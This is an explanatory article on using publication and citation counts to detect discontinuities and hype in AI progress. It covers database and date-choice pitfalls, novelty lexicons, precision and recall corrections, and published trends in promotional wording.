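# Measuring discontinuities and hype in AI progress from publications and citations

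## What counts as a discontinuity, and what counts as hype

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can come from many small improvements or from a few large ones. A discontinuity is a single advance far above what the earlier trend predicted for its date. Forecasters measure its size by how many more years progress at the old rate would have taken to reach the same point. To find out whether AI has had discontinuities, they can look at performance records or at scientific papers, each of which has a date and cites the earlier work it builds on.

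Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, their words and their citations. Possible signs of a jump in AI progress include authors writing "breakthrough" more often, a topic suddenly filling the conferences, and later papers citing one work far more than similar work. All of these can also happen without a jump. Researchers compete for attention and funding, and some of them exaggerate ordinary results, which is roughly what people mean by hype.

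### Why forecasters care about jumps

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work), the research group AI Impacts gives two main reasons why discontinuities matter. A large jump could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, a lead too big for rivals to contest, and it could make everything depend on a single deployment. Neither is likely if the best system is only slightly better than the second best. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds that when each model release is a much bigger step than the last, society never sees the ill effects of moderately powerful systems before it has to deal with very powerful ones.

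The case for preparing early for advanced AI depends on lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. The economist Robin Hanson explained why in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, using an example in which the average estimate puts advanced AI two centuries away. If it will arrive in one lump at an unpredictable moment, the chance of it arriving next year is 1 in 200, which Hanson grants is high enough to justify starting now. If it will arrive through many small steps, the date might vary by 10% either way, people can see roughly how far along they are, and most of the work can wait. Hanson, who argued against the one-lump scenario in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky more than a decade before the interview, regards citations as one of the most concrete measures of lumpiness.

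Large jumps seem uncommon. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 historical trends in technologies from bridges to explosives. Only ten events produced a clear break from trend equal to a century or more of earlier progress. On average, such breaks supplied 14% of the total progress in a trend. That share is probably lower for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

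A forecaster can worry about acceleration without expecting a discontinuity, because an acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress and may occur without any single large step. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if AI systems take over AI research and development. They calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They assume that research effort keeps producing progress at the rates other researchers have estimated from past data and that no other bottleneck appears, and they stress how uncertain both assumptions are. AI Impacts remarks that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before.

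Fast but steady progress can look like a discontinuity when a developer releases models infrequently. If progress sped up to ten times its old pace, a developer that released one model a year would fit ten years of progress at the old rate into a single release, which is where AI Impacts starts to count a "moderate" discontinuity. Weekly test scores inside the company would still follow a smooth curve.

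### Four things one rising curve can mean

Suppose a forecaster records one number a year for six years, and the curve turns upward in year four. The figures below are invented. In the last two rows, the best test score rises by two points every year, and in the last row the topic's share of papers stays constant.

| What changed | Quantity | Yr 1 | Yr 2 | Yr 3 | Yr 4 | Yr 5 | Yr 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
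| Jump in capability | Best score on a fixed test | 10 | 12 | 14 | 40 | 42 | 44 |
| Lasting acceleration | Best score on a fixed test | 10 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 24 | 29 |
| More attention | Papers on the topic, per 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| Stronger wording | Abstracts with "breakthrough", per 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

In the jump case, the old rate predicts a score of 16 in year four. The actual score is 40, twelve years early, and progress then returns to two points a year. In the acceleration case, the score in year four is only three points above the old line, or a year and a half of progress, and nobody would call that a jump. But the rate has risen to five points a year, so by year six the score is four and a half years ahead and the lead is still growing.

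The attention series triples in a year although the systems improve no faster than before. New funding, a convenient new dataset, or fashion could cause this. In the wording series, the number of researchers, their topic, and their steady rate of progress stay the same, but four times as many of them use the word "breakthrough".

These changes often occur together, which makes them hard to separate. The aircraft speed record shows two at once. AI Impacts finds that the Fairey Delta 2 flight of 1956 set a record 19 years ahead of trend, and that the average yearly gain then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. A jump in capability may also draw in researchers and excite the people who write abstracts, so that all four series rise within a few years. Publications directly show only attention and wording, so anyone who works from them has to infer capability or measure it elsewhere.

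### Hype as a gap between claim and result

In its broad sense, hype is close to attention. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes technology hype as a trajectory of rising expectations and attention, often followed by disappointment. A narrower definition is easier to test. It treats hype as wording that claims more novelty or importance than the results support, so identifying hype requires comparing a paper's wording with its results.

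The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, argues that hype is inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of scientific work or of the evidence for those benefits. She includes "inappropriate" because nearly every scientific claim goes somewhat beyond its data. In her account, how far is too far depends on the audience and the consequences of being wrong, so two careful readers may disagree about the same abstract. She also describes hype by omission. Many news stories about platelet-rich plasma injections for sports injuries quoted satisfied athletes without saying that the treatment worked or mentioning the lack of supporting evidence. A search for excited adjectives could easily miss such stories.

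*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives example claims of increasing strength about one disease hypothesis. The weak claim is that an AI system proposed a testable candidate mechanism. The moderate claim is that particular laboratory assays supported the mechanism, and the strong claim is that the mechanism establishes a general principle of the disease. The overstrong claim is that the system discovered a clinically validated therapy. This last claim is hype if the researchers have only run the assays, but accurate if clinical trials have succeeded.

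Some studies define hype by wording alone. Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, had three annotators judge adjectives of novelty in 550 sentences from grant abstracts. In the cases they could settle, the annotators labelled "novel" as hype 36% of the time and "revolutionary" 100% of the time. The second figure follows largely from the instructions, which put "revolutionary" on a list of words to treat as hyperbole. Batalo and colleagues point out that penicillin really was revolutionary. The labels are a reasonable guide to promotional style, but they don't show whether the research deserved the praise.

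Counting the abstracts that claim a breakthrough can't show whether a field is producing more breakthroughs or more hype. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 abstracts make the claim, and 8 of those claims hold up. Ten years later, 40 in every 1,000 make it. If 32 of those hold up, the rate of breakthroughs has quadrupled and authors are as honest as before. If only 8 hold up, the rate hasn't changed and most of the claims are hype.

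AI has an advantage here because many of its claims refer to test scores that other people can check. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examines the phrase "state of the art", which often appears in more than 30% of abstracts at major AI conferences. On ten public benchmarks, Oh tested whether the model with the better average also won by a meaningful margin, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and kept its lead when a few datasets were removed. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the model with the better average failed at least one of these tests. This is good evidence that a better average often means less than the phrase suggests. It doesn't measure how often papers hype their results, because Oh compared models on leaderboards and did not check individual abstracts against their own results.

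### What a publication record contains

A publication record is the catalogue entry for a paper. It usually holds the title, the authors and their institutions, the abstract, some keywords, the place of publication, the reference list and a date. Researchers search titles and abstracts for a lexicon, which is a fixed list of words or phrases. They use keywords to follow topics and link reference lists to see which papers cite which. The set of publications they analyze is called the corpus. Measuring hype also requires evidence of the size of the result, but a record seldom has a field for this, so researchers have to get it from the full paper or another source.

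The choice of publication date can move a supposed jump from one year to the next, since a paper may wait a year between first posting and conference publication. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) appeared on 13 February and in a revised version on 5 March, a difference that is trivial for a study of decades. A larger gap in the record is that advances kept inside a company may produce no paper. In the same paper, 17 of 25 interview participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced research skills for internal use.

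Raw counts mislead because the number of AI papers has grown so quickly. If "breakthrough" appears in 50 of 1,000 abstracts one year and in 120 of 3,000 some years later, the count has more than doubled, but the share of abstracts containing the word has fallen from 5% to 4%. A share can also be calculated as the term's fraction of all words in a period, which can give a different result. When abstracts get longer, each one has more chances to include the word, so the share of papers can rise even if authors use the word no more often per page.

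Social scientists say a measure has construct validity if it tracks what it is said to measure. People can apply a label consistently even if it lacks this validity. In the study by Batalo and colleagues, annotators reached agreement scores of 0.94 to 0.98 after discussing their disagreements, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They could apply the label almost identically, but their agreement doesn't establish whether the label picks out exaggerated science. Similarly, a valid count of "breakthrough" as a measure of discontinuities should rise when performance jumps and stay flat when only attention grows, which nobody can check from the count alone.

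### What to settle before counting

Counting discontinuities first requires deciding which jumps to count and how large they must be. AI Impacts illustrates its definition with a 2007 jump in chess program ratings worth a little over five years of progress. Its later investigation looked for jumps of more than ten years and reports none in chess. Both statements are correct, because the 2007 jump is smaller than the later threshold.

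The quantity being measured matters at least as much. AI Impacts finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, though the drug may have deserved to be called "revolutionary". Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. A claim that AI "jumped" is therefore incomplete without a specified measure.

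A claim of discontinuity is also hype if it doesn't specify a period and an expected trend, because analysts can then choose a curve after seeing the data and make the same jump look large or small. For example, both an exponential curve and a hyperbola fit the record of warship sizes. When the steamship *Great Eastern* appeared in the nineteenth century, it was some 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

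Finally, a reader should decide in advance what result would count against a proposed measure. Take the proposal that the share of AI abstracts containing "breakthrough" detects performance jumps of ten or more years' progress. Testing it requires choosing the benchmarks, the time allowed for the word to spread (perhaps two years), and the size of the expected rise (for instance, a doubling). The proposal fails if the share doubles just as often after years without such jumps, or if it stays the same after jumps. Without these criteria, a reader could attribute almost any rise in the word's use to some impressive result from around the same time.

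## Choosing the publications to count

A forecaster who wants to test whether use of the word "breakthrough" tracks jumps in performance needs a set of publications in which to count it. This involves choosing, usually in this order, a database, a definition of AI, the types of document to include, the date to give each paper, and the total to divide by. One of these choices determines whether AI patents seem to be slowing down or speeding up, and another made the number of physics papers seem to nearly double when most of the increase wasn't real.

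### The database

Databases cover different literature. Scopus and Web of Science are commercial indexes of mainly peer-reviewed work. The Lens is an open database that merges records from several others. arXiv is a server for preprints, papers that authors share without waiting for peer review, and much AI research appears there first. The number of papers in any of these can grow because coverage has expanded, even if researchers are not producing more. Mathematics papers on arXiv began to multiply in 2002, for example, because more mathematicians had started using the site.

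The researcher also has to be able to retrieve the records. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*, Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) chose The Lens partly because a program can query it. Google Scholar has no public interface for automated queries, and millions of papers are too many to search for by hand.

The number of results that a search engine displays for a phrase such as "AI breakthrough" is a poor measure of how many publications there are. The total is usually an estimate, so the same query can give a different number the next day, and nobody can inspect the full list of results. It also includes duplicates, since one paper can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a copy on its author's website. Suppose every paper has a published version, and the proportion that also has a preprint rises from 20% to 80%.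 Hits per 100 papers then rise from 120 to 180, a 50% increase without any extra research. The index also changes as the search engine adds old journals and drops dead pages, so a count of 2015 papers run today isn't comparable with the same count run in 2016.

A proper catalogue has a total that other people can check. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page listed 2,980,812 submissions as of 12 March 2026, excluding 2,431 articles migrated from elsewhere and 156 deleted ones.

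### What counts as AI

Most researchers define AI with a list of search phrases. Hajkowicz and colleagues used 214 phrases from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). OECD analysts had extracted candidate phrases from papers already classed as AI and had a panel of experts check them. A publication qualified if its title, abstract or keywords contained at least one phrase. About 3.1 million of the 137 million publications from 1960 to 2021 qualified.

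Another reasonable list would have selected different papers. When Hajkowicz and colleagues compared the 214 OECD phrases with other researchers' list, 25 had an exact match, 76 had a possible match, and 113 had none, largely because the OECD list covers subfields such as computer vision in more detail. Any fixed list also becomes outdated. The OECD published its phrases in 2020, so they can't include terms that researchers coined later, and a count that relies on them may miss the newest topics when those topics start to grow quickly.

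Patents show most clearly how much the definition of AI matters. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applied four definitions to US patents from 1990 to 2019.

| Definition | What it looks for | AI patents found | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Terms from neural networks, robotics and language processing | 54,000 | Accelerating since the 2000s |
| Science | Links to scientific research on AI | 178,000 | Slowing in recent years |
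| WIPO (World Intellectual Property Organization) | AI hardware and software | 159,000 | Accelerating since the 2000s |
| USPTO (US Patent and Trademark Office) | AI used widely within other inventions | 595,000 | Slowing in recent years |

A forecaster could report either an acceleration or a slowdown from the same patent office's records.

Two other results from this study are easy to misquote. Hötte and colleagues write that "between 3% and 17% of all US patents in 2019" count as AI patents under at least one approach. The range most likely runs from the narrowest definition to the broadest, since the patents that meet at least one definition should make up a single percentage. All four definitions agree on only 1.4% of AI patents, meaning 1.4% of the 732,000 patents that at least one definition picked out, not of all US patents.

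The 1.4% figure also slightly overstates the disagreement. The keyword definition found only 54,000 patents, so the four definitions could have agreed on at most about 7% of the total. Still, fewer than one in five of the keyword patents met all three other definitions. Hötte and colleagues recommend using several definitions rather than choosing one. For anyone looking for discontinuities, that means running the count under each definition and distrusting a jump that appears under only one.

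### Which documents to include

The Lens held 224 million records for 1960 to 2021. Hajkowicz and colleagues dropped about 87 million of them (39%) because they were not peer-reviewed books, chapters, journal articles or conference papers. This filter excludes news items and editorials, in which "breakthrough" may describe somebody else's work. It also excludes preprints, so new topics appear in the counts later.

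Including preprints brings back the duplicate problem unless the researcher matches each preprint to its published version. It can also change the wording being measured, because authors often rewrite an abstract after review. A corpus that shifts from journal articles to preprints could therefore show a change in language even if the writing in each format stays the same. The simplest safeguard is to count each document type separately before combining them.

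### Which date to use

Early in 2026, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit wondered whether AI programs had begun to produce large numbers of papers in his field. In *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026), he used arXiv's search page to count papers in high-energy theory and found that the January total had risen by 73% in a year. A reader pointed out that the search had used the date of each paper's latest revision. When Woit repeated the count with original submission dates, the rise was 13%.

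| January of | By latest revision | By original submission |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 583 | 510 |
| 2023 | 531 | 490 |
| 2024 | 626 | 501 |
| 2025 | 659 | 544 |
| 2026 | 1,137 | 617 |

arXiv's search form uses the latest-revision date by default. The blogger sgnoohc (2026) had an AI assistant rerun the searches, and the results matched Woit's original figures except in one month, which was off by two papers. So the counting was accurate, and the error came entirely from misinterpreting the date.

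Suppose authors submit 100 papers every month and revise each one exactly six months later. At the end of December, a researcher counts the year's papers by the date of their latest revision. The count is 200 for each month from July to December. Half of those papers were submitted that month and haven't been revised yet, and the other half were submitted six months earlier and revised that month. The count is only 100 for each month from January to June, all of them revisions of papers from the previous year. Output seems to double in July, although the number of submissions stayed the same.

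Fowlie (2026), a physicist, doubted that authors had started revising more and ran a more realistic simulation with random numbers of papers and random review times. It produced the same surge in the latest months. A false surge of this kind will have moved to later months if the search is repeated six months later.

An arXiv identifier shows the month in which arXiv first announced the paper. According to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, this can differ from the month of submission. The difference could mislead someone trying to match a rise in papers to a particular model release.

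### What to divide by

Hajkowicz and colleagues measure AI publications as a share of all publications. The share was 0.02% in 1960, stayed under 1% until 1995, and rose to 3% by 2017 and 5.3% by 2021. Within computer science alone, the 2021 share was 25.7%.

Measuring growth in ratios rather than percentage points can reverse a ranking of fields. From 2020 to 2021, AI's share of dentistry papers rose from 0.9% to 1.7%, the fastest proportional growth of any broad field. In computer science, the share rose from 22.7% to 25.7%, a proportional increase of only 13% but almost four times as many percentage points as in dentistry.

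When measuring how often a word is used, a broad denominator can produce a trend even if no field changes how it writes. Suppose "breakthrough" always appears in 4% of AI abstracts and 1% of all others. If AI papers grow from 5% to 30% of the corpus, the overall share of abstracts with the word rises from 1.15% to 1.9%, a 65% increase. Dividing by AI papers alone removes this effect, although the same thing can happen within AI when a subfield that uses the word more often grows faster than the rest.

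Hajkowicz and colleagues use their long series to ask whether the current boom will end as earlier ones did. In the usual history, AI had a "spring" from 1956 to 1974 and another from 1981 to 1987. A "winter" followed each, the second lasting until 1993. Most historians blame the winters on hype, saying that investors expected too much and then abruptly cut funding. Hajkowicz and colleagues think another winter is not imminent and may never come in the same form. They argue that the present surge far exceeds the earlier ones in the number of papers and the range of fields, and that better hardware, software and cloud computing have removed old barriers. They accept that some of the surge may be hype or trend-following.

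Paper counts are weak support for this view because they did not reliably follow the earlier booms and busts. AI's share of computer science papers fell from 3.7% in 1970 to 1.9% in 1980, which fits the first winter. But it rose from 6.9% in 1990 to 12.4% in 2000, even though the second winter covered the first few years of the 1990s. Figures ten years apart can't rule out a dip in between, but they do suggest that a field can keep publishing more while its funders lose faith, so forecasters shouldn't take a rising count as evidence that the technology is meeting expectations.

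### The recent growth in paper numbers

Language models have changed how papers are worded and made them quicker to produce. Early analyses found that the number of papers grew less than many people expected. *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, by the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (paulgp), compares annual growth in arXiv papers before and after 2024. Growth rose from 14% to 19% in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics. In machine learning, where he had expected the largest jump, it was 18% in both periods.

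*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examines the records of nearly all arXiv papers from about the past 20 years. Most categories had sped up slightly if at all, but "artificial intelligence" had more than quadrupled in recent years. arXiv lists machine learning as a separate category, which grew steadily. A forecaster could count either category as "AI papers" and would find steady growth or an explosion depending on the choice.

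Brand also measured output per author, and the result depends on which authors he followed and how he divided the credit. Among people who had posted a paper before 2020, the number of papers per person rose sharply. When he divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person was lower and fairly flat. For example, if a researcher goes from writing two papers a year with one colleague to appearing on four papers a year with four authors each, her paper count doubles but her share of the credit stays at one paper a year. Among authors new to arXiv each year, Brand found no real change after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

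Brand also found no clear rise in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper. AI reviewers examined 4,800 proofs and flagged errors slightly more often in papers from 2025 than in earlier ones. Brand did this work informally, with heavy use of an AI coding assistant, so the finer details need independent checking. It is more certain that the result depends on how coauthors share credit, because simple arithmetic means larger teams raise one measure and not the other.

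The totals have since grown much faster. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, or growth of about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. arXiv's monthly series counts only new submissions, so revisions can't explain this rise, although they did in Woit's case. According to the Russian news outlet The Insider, the "artificial intelligence" category grew more than sixfold in those two years while the others roughly doubled. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Brand had both published by June 2026, so much of the increase may have come after their data ended.

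The number of papers has been growing faster, and Boboris attributes this partly to AI tools that make some research tasks easier. Even if the share of papers claiming a breakthrough had stayed constant, the number of such claims would have nearly doubled in two years.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person to two submissions a month. The limit applies only to whoever uploads the paper, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Submissions have kept growing so far, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts the October total at 42,000. Any later slowdown might still come from the limit, so researchers should mark the date on their charts.

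### What publications miss

Some of the most important AI results never go through a journal or conference. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) start from the view that developers now establish the state of the art mainly through press releases and company blog posts. They collected every benchmark, or standard test, that 11 major developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks, and 112 of the announcements highlighted at least one. The data show that many performance claims appear outside the academic literature, but they cover only one year, so they can't show how quickly the claims moved there.

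A researcher could add company posts to the corpus, but it is hard to measure trends from them. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% of the benchmarks were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one model release. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, sometimes from one of their own releases to the next. A company that switches to a more flattering test can therefore appear to have made a jump. Baack and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks currently serve marketing more than scientific comparison. Posts are still useful for dating a claim, as long as the researcher measures the size of the advance on a test that stayed the same.

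Other results stay inside the company unless it decides to release them. Thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has shared figures for how the perplexity of its base models changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Such figures could reveal a discontinuity that no paper mentions. Failures are also underreported. Hajkowicz and colleagues note that unsuccessful AI studies are hard to publish, which makes the literature look more successful than the research behind it.

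Papers appear months after the research they report. According to Baack and colleagues, the main AI conferences publish papers five to six months after the submission deadline, and the research is done before that deadline. A forecaster can allow for a constant delay, which only shifts the curve, but a shrinking delay changes its shape. If the typical wait falls from twelve months to six over a year, that year's publications contain eighteen months of research. The count rises by 50% and then falls back, even though researchers worked at the same pace throughout. The spread of preprints has shortened the wait like this, so a temporary rise in papers on a new topic may only mean that researchers started posting their work before the conference published it.

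## Counting breakthrough and novelty words

Counting claims of novelty in a dated corpus takes six steps: building a lexicon, cleaning the text, matching the lexicon against the text, reading a sample of the matches by hand, correcting the count for the errors in that sample, and reporting a share with its uncertainty. Most of the large published counts stop after the third step. The last three steps matter a great deal for a rare word such as "breakthrough", because ordinary error rates can make a rise look like a fall.

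### Building the lexicon

Single words make poor search terms. "First" appears in "the first study to show", which is a novelty claim (an author's explicit statement that the work is new or the first of its kind), but also in "first, we collected the samples". Longer phrases include some of the context needed to tell such uses apart. Kousha and Thelwall (2026) built a lexicon of three-word phrases in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* and describe each step in enough detail for others to copy.

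Their corpus was about 99,000 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, the national assessment of research quality. They first removed copyright notices and the headings that some journals require, such as "Originality/value", because a compulsory heading isn't evidence of what the author chose to claim. They put the text in lower case, replaced hyphens and punctuation with spaces, and kept small words such as "of" and "not". A program then listed the 30,303 three-word sequences found in at least 50 abstracts overall, or in at least 20 within one of the REF's four broad subject groups.

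A small language model, Gemma 3 12B, classified each phrase separately and kept 810 as likely signs of a novelty claim. Kousha and Thelwall then rated those 810 independently. Both accepted 282, both rejected 444, and they disagreed on the other 84. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.79 out of a maximum of 1. The lexicon includes only the 282 phrases that both accepted, such as "the first evidence" and "a novel mechanism", and excludes vaguer wording such as "this article contributes".

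Each abstract that contained at least one of the 282 phrases counted once. A phrase had to appear as whole words within a single sentence. Of the 98,820 abstracts, 17,257 (17.5%) contained at least one.

This lexicon has two weaknesses for finding breakthroughs. First, the frequency cutoff excludes rare phrases, and none of the 282 phrases contains the word "breakthrough", so a forecaster would have to add phrases for the strongest claims by hand. Second, the raters agreed about phrases in isolation, which is easier than agreeing about sentences. For example, the listed phrase "in the first" would match "in the first week of treatment". Kousha and Thelwall did not check the matches in context, so the proportion of the 17.5% that are real novelty claims is unknown.

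### Whether novelty phrases mark novel research

Kousha and Thelwall built the lexicon to study ChatGPT, which had scored each article on the REF's four-point scale from its title and abstract alone. Articles with a novelty phrase scored higher on average in all four subject groups, by 0.08 to 0.11 points. The gap was widest for originality. In health and life sciences it was 0.116 points for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour.

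Articles with novelty phrases may be more original, or ChatGPT may be responding to the wording itself. Kousha and Thelwall warn that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The REF had deleted its expert scores for individual articles, so they could compare ChatGPT's scores only with departmental averages. Relative to those averages, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases more favourably in 33 of 34 subject areas, but these could still be the better papers within each department.

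Experiments suggest that wording accounts for at least some of the effect. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which language models rewrote 120 conference submissions to make the novelty claims more assertive or more cautious. AI reviewers generally gave the assertive versions higher scores and the cautious versions lower ones, although this varied between models. Asking a language model to rate the same abstracts is therefore a poor way to validate a novelty lexicon, since the lexicon and the ratings may depend on the same words.

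### From a raw count to a corrected share

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "breakthrough" appears in 200 of 10,000 AI abstracts in one year and in 900 of 60,000 some years later. The count has grown to 4.5 times its earlier level, but the share has fallen from 2.0% to 1.5%.

Some of these matches are mistakes, and the search also misses some claims. Precision is the fraction of matches that really are breakthrough claims. Recall is the fraction of all real claims that the search finds. If precision in the later year is 60%, then 540 of the 900 matches are real. If recall is 75%, those 540 are three quarters of the real claims, so the corpus contains 720 of them, or 1.2% of abstracts. As a formula:

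corrected share = raw share × precision ÷ recall

If precision and recall are the same in both years, the correction lowers both shares by the same proportion, so the relative change between them stays the same. Precision and recall may well differ between years, though, because authors change how they use a word. The table keeps recall at 75% in both years and varies only the precision in the earlier year.

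| Precision in the earlier year | Corrected share, earlier year | Corrected share, later year | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.1% | 1.2% | Slight rise |
| 60% | 1.6% | 1.2% | Falls by a quarter |
| 90% | 2.4% | 1.2% | Falls by half |

A researcher therefore has to read a sample from each period. Estimating precision takes fairly little reading. If 120 of 200 randomly chosen matches from the later year are real claims, precision is probably between 53% and 67%. Allowing for that uncertainty alone, the corrected share is between 1.1% and 1.3%.

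Recall is much harder to estimate. In this example, the search missed 180 claims among the 59,100 abstracts that don't contain the word, so a random sample of 1,000 of those abstracts would contain about three missed claims. Finding three is compatible with about 40 to 520 missed claims in the full set, which would put the corrected share between 1.0% and 1.8%. The standard margin of error for 900 matches in 60,000 abstracts, ±0.1 percentage points, leaves out nearly all of this uncertainty. Researchers would find missed claims faster by reading more of the abstracts that contain related words, such as "unprecedented", as long as they then weight the results to match the whole corpus.

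### What the large counts found

The best-known count predates AI writing tools. Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, searched PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical papers, for 25 positive words, including "novel", "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented". On average, 2.0% of records from 1974 to 1980 had at least one of these words in the title or abstract, compared with 17.5% in 2014. The same words became only 46% more common in published books between 1975 and 2009, so a general change in written English doesn't fully explain the increase.

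Longer texts explain part of the increase. The linguist Mark Liberman counted the words again on the blog Language Log and found that 40.4% of PubMed's 1975 titles had an abstract, compared with 85.8% in 2014. Abstracts had also grown longer. In his data, the share of records with a positive word rose tenfold, but the frequency of positive words rose only about fourfold, from 292 to 1,152 per million words. Vinkers and colleagues had argued that longer abstracts would also have raised the share of records with neutral words such as "blood" and "kidney", which stayed flat. But if texts get longer and the share with "blood" doesn't change, authors must be using "blood" less often per page, so the neutral words are not a reliable comparison.

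Vinkers and colleagues chose their words by discussion, whereas Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, took theirs from 901,717 abstracts of successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found 1,888 adjectives whose frequency had changed significantly between 1985 and 2020. After technical terms were removed, two of the researchers read examples of the remaining adjectives and kept the 139 that were promotional in more than 30% of uses. Of these, 130 had become more common.

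The selection probably exaggerates the upward trend somewhat. The examples all came from 2020, so a promotional word popular in 1985 but fallen out of use by 2020 could not qualify. With a 30% threshold, a listed word can also be neutral most of the time.

The share of grant abstracts with at least one of the 139 adjectives rose from 72% to 97%. A share that high can barely grow further, even if authors keep adding such words to each abstract. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* applies the same list to another field and reports that the share rose by about 40% between 1985 and 2020, from 67% to 93%, while the average number of listed adjectives per abstract more than doubled, from 1.1 to 2.6. For a long lexicon, occurrences per 1,000 words are a better measure than the share of abstracts with at least one listed word.

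A lexicon can also give different results in a new corpus. Only 87 of the 139 adjectives became more common in orthopaedics, whereas 133 did in the 2.4 million journal abstracts from NIH-funded research that Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) searched for *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*. They caution that "significant" mostly meant "important" in the grant applications but refers mainly to statistical significance in journal abstracts.

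### Hype words in computer science

Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted the 139 hype terms in the abstracts of 17 million journal articles in 23 fields, published between 2000 and 2024. They divided each count by the number of words in the abstract, which avoids the length problem. The rate rose in every field, with a marked increase from 2023. Business had the highest rate for most of the period, but computer science has since overtaken it.

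The ranking is weaker evidence than the trend because the word list comes from biomedical grant applications. It includes "robust", "efficient" and "scalable", which in computer science often describe measurable technical properties. Comparing computer science with its own past avoids most of this problem, unless the field has shifted towards topics that use those terms.

Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI writing tools caused the recent increase. They scored each abstract on 300 terms that language models overuse, then compared the top and bottom quarters of papers in computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics. The top quarter used about 30% more hype terms. Some of that difference arises because "groundbreaking" is on both lists. Authors who like strong wording may also be more likely to use the tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much hype the tools add.

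The count closest to AI research is in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026). In abstracts from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, the rate of sensational words rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024. The rate rose more slowly in arXiv papers outside machine learning, and the gap widened faster after 2022. Rangarajan and Krishnan say their word categories capture language that goes beyond the evidence, but a word count alone can't show this.

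### Why "novel" can decline while hype rises

An informal count from 2026 seems to contradict these results. *AI Research Is Eating Itself*, a blog post by untitledlife, covers about 106,000 abstracts posted in four arXiv categories between January 2025 and March 2026. It reports that "novel", "significant", "challenges" and "various" became less common. The blogger doesn't know whether this is because research has improved or because reviewers have started to punish padding.

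The findings barely conflict because they cover different periods. The data from Cunningham and colleagues and the NeurIPS series both end in 2024, before the blog's data begin, and a word can become more common for two decades and then decline for a year. The blog also covers preprints, while the other two counts cover journal articles and accepted conference papers.

Even over the same period and in the same papers, one word can decline while the total rises. Suppose "novel" falls from 4 to 3 uses per 1,000 words, while the other 138 terms together rise from 8 to 11. The total rises from 12 to 14, but a researcher who tracked only "novel" would report that authors had become more modest.

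The blog's finding deserves less weight than the large counts because the blog reports neither the size of the decline nor a margin of error. It is still a useful warning against relying on a single word. A forecaster should publish the series for each word as well as the total, so readers can see whether one or two words drive the trend.

### Word sense, negation and labelled sentences

Liberman's recount also found many positive words used without a positive meaning. "Bright" described honey, sunlight and a red glow. "Supportive" usually described medical care. Some authors wrote that a model was "not unique" or that an effect was "not remarkable", which a simple search counts as praise.

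Counts of "breakthrough" have similar problems. Doctors write about breakthrough pain and breakthrough infections, and chemists plot breakthrough curves. In AI abstracts, authors may use the word to praise other people's work ("recent breakthroughs in language models") or to report the lack of a breakthrough ("no breakthrough has yet solved this problem"). Researchers should label authors' claims about their own work separately from mentions of earlier work. Mentions of earlier work may be the better sign of a real jump, since authors have less to gain from praising other people's results, but these mentions would appear later.

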